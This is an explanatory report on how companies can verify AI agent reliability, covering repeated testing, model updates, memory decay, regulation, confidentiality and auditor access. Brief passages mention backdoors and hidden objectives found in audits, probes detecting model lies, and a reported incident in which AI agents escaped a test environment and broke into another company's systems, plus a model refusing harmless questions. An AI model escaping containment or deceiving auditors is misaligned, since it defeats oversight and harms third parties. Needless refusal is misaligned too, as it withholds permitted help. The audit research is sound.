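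Fixing the faults that testing reveals does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and each later one takes longer to find. In one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 it was about 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

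Another idea is to combine several moderately reliable systems, but this helps less if they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two agents each fail in 1% of cases and a wrong result gets through only when both fail. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate of 0.01%. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the other more likely. Pan, Hong and Xie cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates in this way.

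Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives an input only once a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, needs 16 days of testing for the one-in-a-billion target. The supplier of an agent that drafts a few hazard tables a month can likewise run it far more often in testing than in use, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long test series feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the oracle, which judges the answers, could be trusted.

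Testing is still useful at ordinary levels of reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. How much a company can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Few office tasks need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and 299 runs are feasible for an agent that sorts invoices if a script can check each result. Reliability is hardest to show for work like the hazard table, where a mistake can hurt people and an expert has to check every result.

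### Whether better models will settle the matter

The evidence is mixed on whether reliability keeps up with ability, so better models may not soon make these calculations unnecessary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

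If *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent solves task *t*, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

A task that the agent solves in all five runs contributes 1 to the consistency score, and so does a task that it never solves. Four successes out of five contribute 0.36, and three contribute 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. Five runs also give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task should score 0, but would score about 0.2 on average because, by chance, it would solve some tasks in four or five runs and others in one or none.

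Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and how well the agents predicted their own success. Over two years of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

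Calibration improved more clearly. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Recent models, especially Claude models, came closer to this than older ones. But a company also needs to know which results to check. An agent that gives every hazard row a confidence of 70%, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the engineer choose which rows to review. On GAIA, models did not get noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and some of the newest did worse. On τ-bench they generally improved, but for most models, setting aside low-confidence results was still hardly better than setting aside results at random.

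The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and only 26 airline tasks. Its models are also older than those companies could buy by late 2026. The results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can differ, but weaker evidence of how much they differ now.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability is not a separate problem because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept that a model that never makes a mistake will be consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ in what matters most to a user, which is whether they fail on tasks that the company can identify and avoid or fail unpredictably.

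Even on easy questions, the strongest models still score lower when they must answer correctly every time than they do on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

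Small differences between models on a single try became large when every try had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and by 29.4 points on the second, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

These results partly support the objection, because newer models were more dependable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. Models also fail less often in everyday use than on this test, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters less for an agent that works mainly with text. The models answered in one step without tools, whereas an agent might correct a mistake at a later step or build on it, so the results do not show how often a whole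 agent run would fail.

If errors had been random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have got all 16 answers right in only 61% of groups. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A company can find the first kind of failure with one run per case, but it may miss the second kind unless it repeats the runs. Even a consistent failure is hard to generalise from, because a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. If the brake supplier finds that its agent always misreads one workshop report, it still has little idea which similar reports the agent will misread.

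## When the agent changes after it was tested

A run count is evidence about next month's work only if the company is still using the agent it tested. Often the agent has changed by then. This lasting kind of change, called adaptation, can happen without anyone at the company deciding on it or even noticing.

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
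| Memory | The agent saves a note that a certain valve fault is minor | The agent | Nobody, unless someone reads the notes |
| Document store | A department revises the rating guideline that the agent looks up | Company staff | The department, but perhaps not the agent's testers |
| Training | The company trains the model further on its own past tables | The company or a contractor | The company |
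| Prompts and tools | An engineer rewrites an instruction, or a vendor changes how a search tool ranks results | Engineers or vendors | Whoever made the change |
| Hosted model | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | The provider | The provider, and customers if it tells them |

The table includes a revised guideline, because the agent will consult it in every later project, but leaves out a new failure report about the brake under study, because that report is part of the input for that one job.

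If the brake agent produces more bad tables than last month, it has not necessarily adapted. For each possible job *x*, let *q*(*x*) be its share of the supplier's work. Let *f*(*x*, *s*) be the chance that the agent fails at it in configuration *s*, meaning a particular combination of model, prompts, tools, documents and memory. The overall failure rate is

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*, *s*).

Non-determinism makes the number of failures vary by chance around this rate even when *q* and *s* stay the same. Adaptation changes *s*, while drift in the outside world changes *q*, for example when the supplier wins more projects on electric cars. An engineer can often tell these causes apart by rerunning old jobs several times. If the agent now fails more of them than chance would explain, the agent has changed. If it does as well as before on old jobs but badly on new ones, the work has probably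 changed.

### What 299 clean runs are worth after a model change

Suppose the brake agent has completed the 299 clean, representative runs needed to claim a failure rate below 1%, and the provider then replaces the model. Those runs are evidence about the old configuration, so the safety manager needs another assumption to apply them to the new one.

Test runs of the old model still count if the new model behaves identically on the supplier's jobs. They also count if the new model is at least as good on every kind of job. A higher benchmark score does not establish that it is, because an average can rise while performance on some jobs gets worse.

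The manager could instead assume a limit on how much has changed. If the old and new agents differ in success or failure on at most a share *d* of jobs, then

*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *d*,

because every job that the new agent fails is either one that the old agent also failed or one on which the two differ. With an old failure rate below 1% and a *d* of 4%, the new rate is below 5%. But somebody has to measure *d*. A history of harmless updates is a weak substitute. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, ten harmless updates in a row make another one only about 92% likely.

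It is safer to repeat the test, and the old runs make this less work. The supplier's engineers have already approved 299 tables, so a script can compare the new agent's ratings with the approved ones. If 280 tables match and 19 differ, the engineers review only the 19. At a day per table, that takes about a month instead of more than a year. Repeating old tests after a change to check whether what used to work still does is called regression testing.

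The saving depends on correct outputs looking alike, so it would be much smaller for free-text reports, where nearly every new version differs from the approved one. The engineers must also clear any notes the agent kept about the old projects, or it may copy its earlier ratings. If they adjust the prompt until the agent passes these 299 projects, those passes are no longer good evidence of how it will do on future ones.

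### The cost of testing every change

Developers of ordinary software often run regression tests automatically after every code change. This is harder for agents, according to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. One interviewee ran the same model, scaffold and version twice and got different scores, so a failure could be due to chance or to a flaw in the scaffold. The interviewee said that "the regression test itself is broken" and that running it on every code change would cost far too much.

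Running the agent 299 times costs about $500 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid. A team that did this after each of 20 changes a day would spend about $10,000 a day and still miss small regressions. At the significance level and power used earlier for comparing agents, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15% takes about 140 runs of each version, while detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300.

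The teams kept costs down by testing on a representative subset of tasks, running the tests in stages, using smaller models and monitoring the agent after release. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 practitioners, and about three quarters of those who rated such measures considered them effective. A reasonable compromise for the brake supplier would be to run a small test after every edit and all 299 projects before every release, as long as the supplier decides when the agent changes.

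### When the provider changes the model

The provider of a hosted model usually decides when the model changes. An update can alter how an agent plans and uses tools even when the team leaves its own code, prompts and tools alone, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". The update can make the agent better or worse, and rules and fallbacks written for a weaker model may hold back a stronger one. These accounts show that updates cause trouble but not how often, because the researchers did not measure any agent before and after an update.

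Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that ordinary maintenance by providers undermines evaluations even when nobody intends to deceive. A claim that a named model is safe means that some configuration passed the test, and that the name will lead users to that same configuration for as long as anyone relies on the claim. An auditor of conventional software can identify the exact file with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, but a hosted model's name only directs requests to a service. The provider may change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or hardware behind that name.

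In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

To find out how often configurations change, Ristea and Mavroudis tracked a code that OpenAI included in each response to identify the system that produced it. From March to May 2026, they collected 11,600 responses for each of six model names, always with the same prompt and settings. The responses for each name contained between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Four of the names included a date and were supposed to refer to a fixed version, but their responses still contained between 37 and 163 different codes per name.

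These counts show that a customer could not use the code to confirm that a tested system was still in place. They do not show that the models' behaviour changed. A new code may reflect different hardware or server software, and OpenAI does not publish its exact meaning. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and they did not test whether the differences affected the answers. OpenAI has since deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface.

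A provider could solve the problem with attestation, which means running the model in a protected part of the hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to particular weights and settings. Customers could then see any change to the weights or settings. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, key-management systems that do not yet exist for AI services.

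### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Without that cooperation, a customer can only compare the answers with what the advertised model would produce. Researchers have studied this mainly as a way to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared original models with quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer digits. The two versions' benchmark scores were so close that an auditor with a limited number of requests could hardly tell them apart.

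In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) got better results by comparing individual answers. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the provider and many from a trusted local copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer among the local ones by how typical it is. If the models are the same, the ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

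Honest providers complicate such tests, because they choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. Running the advertised model locally, the auditor calculates how surprising each token *y*ₜ of an answer is, *u*ₜ = −log *p*(*y*ₜ). With *e*ₜ as the expected surprise at that position and *v*ₜ as its variance, the answer's score is

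*z* = Σ(*u*ₜ − *e*ₜ) / √(Σ*v*ₜ).

The auditor then picks the temperature at which the scores of all the answers roughly cancel out. This removes most effects of honest settings, which shift all the answers together. Answers from another model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts those with a score above 3. An audit of 200 answers raised the alarm when this count exceeded a threshold of between five and eight, depending on the model and type of request.

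The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the test flagged the service at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues' adapted version of the rank test, with the same allowance for honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried it on.

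The test still misses some model changes. One substitute was the previous release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform. On long answers with default settings, the test detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. On short answers, the test almost never detected services that ran a model at 4-bit precision. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so the test can't be used on the closed models that many companies rent.

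Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that the model was different. To find out whether it now gives lower severity ratings, the brake supplier has to rerun its own projects.

### Agents that get worse as they remember more

An agent with a memory can change after every job, even if nobody updates it. Developers add memory so that the agent can learn from experience, but several experiments have found that it can also unlearn.

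*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through the same puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and rewrote its stored lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only about half of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one. Since the solutions were correct in both cases, the decline came from the repeated rewriting.

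Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, and an agent might fail some by chance, so the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average success was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The no-memory figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose puzzles the agent could solve without memory. The fall between the first and tenth rounds does not depend on that choice.

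In a further experiment, coding agents had full control over their own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some of each agent's decline from its best score is probably chance, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its starting score. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their starting scores, and a company that had tested either agent at its peak would have relied on a score that no longer applied.

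Zhang and colleagues found that agents grouped unrelated experiences together or dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. For example, the brake agent might correctly rate a late build-up of brake pressure as S1 when the car is parking, but store the lesson as "late pressure build-up: S1". In the next project, it would apply that lesson to a car on the motorway.

Deleting a wrong rule that an agent has learned may not get rid of it permanently. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a wrong rule affects how the agent does a job, the agent stores a record of that job, and it later derives the same rule from the record. Their evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with the cycle but does not prove it.

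Wang and colleagues also compared several memory designs on three benchmarks with three models. One design that stores written lessons cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate at household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. Storing plain records of past jobs beat having no memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Their own design also keeps these records, writes new guidance for each job when needed and then discards that guidance. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations.

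Memory is often worth having, but an average improvement can hide losses on individual tasks. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to the agent following a stored item, which was usually wrong. A design that links each lesson to its evidence raised average success by 10.7 points over the agent without memory, but the agent still failed 4.5% of the tasks it had solved without memory.

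If the brake agent updates its memory after every project, its 299 test runs come from 299 slightly different agents, and the deployed agent is different again. The supplier can avoid this by freezing the memory before the test and keeping it frozen in use. It can collect new lessons separately and add them in batches, testing each batch like any other change.

### Freezing the model

European regulators have proposed a similar rule for making medicines. In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicine inspectorates, consulted on a draft of *Annex 22*. For uses of AI that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It therefore states that large language models should not be used for these purposes. In less critical uses, a qualified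 person must remain responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

Manufacturers may still replace a frozen model. They must document any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves, assess whether to test again, and justify any decision not to. They also need a way to detect unauthorised changes, which would be difficult for a customer of a hosted model.

Test results for a frozen model remain evidence about the model in use. The work can still change, however, and the draft requires manufacturers to watch for changes in the input, such as different lighting in front of a camera. Freezing also delays improvements, including corrections of known errors.

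The ban on language models is more debatable. A company could run a language model with fixed weights, no memory and deterministic serving, which would meet both conditions on which the draft bases the ban. A better argument for the ban is that a repeatable model can still react unpredictably to small changes in its input. But that is a reason to require stronger tests, which a company might be able to pass in some uses.

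Many commenters made a related objection. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations Ongoing Changes and What Lies Ahead*, they wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments and held an expert workshop in the summer of 2026. It is reconsidering the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The annex is still a draft. In February 2026 EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027.

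### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that contain AI submit a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but non-binding. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised plans under all three of its main approval routes, and that every change must stay within the device's intended use.

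This lets a maker correct and improve a device much sooner than if it had to apply each time. It also commits the maker to a test and a pass mark before anyone has seen the new version's results, which makes a bad result harder to excuse.

The plan covers only changes that the maker can describe beforehand. Retraining a skin-lesion classifier on images from a new camera fits well, since the maker knows what will change and can measure the effect on images with confirmed diagnoses. The plan cannot cover a provider's unannounced update to a general-purpose model, and it cannot cover the notes an agent writes to itself unless the maker collects them into batches and tests each batch. Approval in advance also requires a test that distinguishes good versions from bad ones, so it helps least where there is no reliable oracle.

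The brake supplier could adopt such a plan without any regulator. It might commit to keeping the old model until the agent reproduces the approved ratings on the old projects with the new model, or until engineers judge every difference to be harmless. The supplier can follow this plan if it runs an open model on its own machines. If it uses a hosted model, it also needs the provider to announce updates and keep the old version running while the engineers check the new one.

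## What confidentiality keeps from the agent and its checkers

The brake supplier can rerun its old projects after a model update only if it is allowed to show them to the model. The projects contain carmakers' crash data and unreleased designs, which the carmakers' contracts may forbid the supplier to share. The model's provider also has secrets, and will not hand over the model for the supplier to test in the supplier's own building. Confidentiality here consists of three restrictions that hinder verification in different ways.

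| Who withholds | From whom | What | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The model provider | Customer data, designs, code | The agent works without relevant documents or on a weaker local model |
| The provider | The company | Weights, training data, hidden reasoning | The company can't tell whether the model had already seen a test |
| Both | Outside auditors | The company's cases, the provider's internals and test reports | Auditors have to accept statements they cannot check |

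Confidentiality limits who may know something. Lifting it would not remove opacity, which means that nobody can tell. If the provider gave the supplier every weight in the model, the supplier would have billions of numbers but still no explanation of why the agent rated a hazard S1. The provider already has those numbers and can't explain the rating from them either.

### When the company's data must stay inside

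A supplier that is not allowed to send out certain documents can leave them out of the agent's input. The agent's answer may then look reasonable given the documents it had. Suppose the only report of a pedestrian hit during a slow parking manoeuvre is confidential. The agent will probably rate the manoeuvre as harmless, and a model judge with the same incomplete files will probably agree. One practitioner interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues called it unfair to compare agents with developers, because "the agents do not have all the information". At another company, a search system that linked requirements, regulations and code ran in the cloud, so it could retrieve only documents stored there.

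The supplier can instead run an open model on its own machines. The agent may then read everything, and the supplier decides when the model changes, but the model is usually less capable. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed this arrangement at AKE Technologies, which programs industrial robots and bans cloud models because its customers' code and data are confidential. The researchers connected a standard coding agent to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, on the company's single H100 graphics processor. Experienced engineers attempted six types of task on two days, eight weeks apart. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it.

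The agent did not help with checking either. In the debugging task, the engineers had to find errors that their team lead had planted, including six logic errors. They left 13 logic errors over three attempts with the agent, compared with 5 over four attempts without it.

These results show that a local agent can fail to help, but they don't show that confidentiality was the cause, because nobody tried a cloud model on the same tasks. Only four engineers took part, and most had little experience with AI. They asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it drifted away from correct solutions because the conversations were so long. The agent also couldn't see the simulated robot. For the second day, the researchers gave it automatic access to the programming manual, and 5 of its 8 solutions then followed the company's coding standards, up from 2 of 10. A company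 can therefore supply some of the information that a local agent lacks.

Confidential inference may spare companies this choice. The provider runs its model in a protected part of the hardware, so the operator can't read the customer's input. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service also publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, and customers can verify them. The supplier would still need its carmakers to accept that encrypted processing on someone else's machine complies with their contracts.

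### Test questions the model may have seen

A test overestimates a model's ability if the questions were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. If a share *c* of the questions is contaminated, and the model answers a fraction *s* of those correctly and a fraction *u* of the others, the measured score is

*cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*.

If 30% of the test questions were in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those and 70% of the others right, it scores 77.5%, although it would get only 70% on new questions. A company that can't search the training data doesn't know how many of the test questions were in it, and so can't correct the score.

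Contamination is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which score inflation grew with both the amount of contamination and model size.

Secrecy has kept the supplier's old projects off the internet, which is an advantage when using them to test models. But each time the supplier tests a hosted model, it sends the projects to the provider in readable form. If the provider stores them and they end up in later training data, the next model may do well on them without being any better at new projects. The supplier faces this risk again after every update because it needs to repeat the test.

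Secrecy also makes the result hard for anyone else to use. A regulator or a second supplier can't rerun a test it isn't allowed to see. Each company then has to build its own test set, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of the result.

### What outside evaluators may see

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), auditors' access usually depends on who they are: a developer's own staff can inspect everything, trusted outside auditors get partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and read outputs.

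*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Each level includes everything in the one before. The levels are meant to clarify what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can conclude |
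|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics covered in training, brief statements about internal tests | Basic assurance, with obvious weaknesses found |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities, sampling settings, further training on the evaluator's data | Settings in use, detailed methods of internal tests | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
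| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal calculations, and full control over further training | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports | Probably the most accurate assessment, including of hidden behaviour |

Token probabilities show why AL2 supports stronger conclusions. Suppose the model gives a 2% probability to the digit 1 after the S in a severity rating. An evaluator with black-box access would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator with token probabilities can read the 2% from a single request, though only for that exact input.

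Charnock and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading developers, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Access determines what an auditor can examine. How far others can rely on the conclusion also depends on what the auditor took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies:

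- **AAL-1:** the auditor tests a particular system over weeks or a few months and largely accepts what the company says. This can't reveal deliberate concealment or gaps between documents and practice.
- **AAL-2:** the auditor gathers direct evidence over months and confirms that the system examined is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.
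- **AAL-3:** the auditor has white-box access and monitors all the company's activities for years, which would reveal most concealment.
- **AAL-4:** the auditor can rule out significant deception even by a determined and well-funded company.

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, incident reports, meeting minutes and staff, with more access for higher assurance levels. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 looks very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The brake supplier could not afford such an audit, but it could use one commissioned by the model provider. It would still have to test the model on brake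 hazards.

### Whether more data can replace access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits, partly because it was unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Later experiments partly supported this. In a 2025 exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only ordinary access missed. Because the first team had both, the result does not show which mattered. In another comparison, deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

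In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor for each of three audit questions. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or examples it had, and how many parameters it contained. They ran each combination 64 times.

They scored estimates of a gap between groups by their average error. For the two detection tasks they used AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

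| Audit question | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
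| Is the reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers and by 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

The first question concerns only outputs, so seeing more of them helps answer it, and the model's internals add little. In the second task, a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the model was equally confident but predicted the opposite. The prediction alone doesn't reveal the swap, so a probe that saw only outputs could only guess, however many queries it made. Each internal layer gave the probe more to compare with the input, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05.

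For detecting lies, access to one internal layer improved the probe more than a large increase in data did. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probe averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with one layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. The tradeoff varied by model, and for Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

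Goyal and colleagues had trained the probes on models instructed to deceive, and these scores fell sharply when they tested the probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training data often lowered the scores further, and so did more access in some cases, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. The obstacle here was opacity, because the auditor could see the model's internal states but did not know which ones indicated lying in general.

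The study therefore supports a narrower version of the 2024 argument, that black-box access is insufficient for some questions and nearly as good as full access for others. Charnock and colleagues say that different forms of access do not appear to be substitutes. They give the example of a backdoor, which may never show in the outputs an auditor samples. Goyal and colleagues found that one form of access could substitute for another mainly when the outputs already contained the answer.

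Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and a better probe might achieve more with the same resources. "Compute" meant only the size of the probe, so the results don't show what an auditor could gain by using more compute to test an agent. If the results apply to the brake supplier, it needs more projects, not the provider's weights, to estimate how often the agent rates severity too low. To check whether the provider answered with the advertised model, the supplier may need something that only the provider can give it.

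### On-site reviews and clean rooms

The simplest way to check a secret is to let a few trusted people see it under supervision. In a clean room, reviewers examine the material in a closed environment and take only their conclusions away. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the controls:

1. The company divides the material by sensitivity and gives each reviewer only what their role requires.
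2. Reviewers work on a separate network, with copying, external drives and screen capture disabled. For the most sensitive items they have to come to the company's premises.
3. The system logs everything they do.
4. Time limits and caps on the number of queries prevent anyone from extracting material in bulk.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked under such a cap when it examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

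These reviews can cover almost any kind of evidence, including interviews and meeting minutes, and need no new technology. But the company under review controls the conditions. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Gomez and colleagues cite another case, in which METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks mainly through Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, without inspecting the underlying evidence.

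Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer that hosts the tests on its own servers may also see the evaluator's questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, criticise many access proposals for protecting the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's.

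### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts agreed software on it.
2. The chip computes a hash of each layer of that software and signs the result with a secret key built in at the factory.
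3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, each over an encrypted connection.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out proprietary sections if the enclave confirms that they call only approved functions, such as matrix addition, that cannot send data out.
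6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute evaluated GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on biology questions. The evaluation took under two hours and used assets that were already public. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test of a commercial model on a private benchmark. The evaluation institute AVERI ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed, covering hazards such as weapons and self-harm. The test ran in an enclave that used a single H100 processor.

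*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encryption slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. It also notes that makers of such hardware have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks to keep overhead low.

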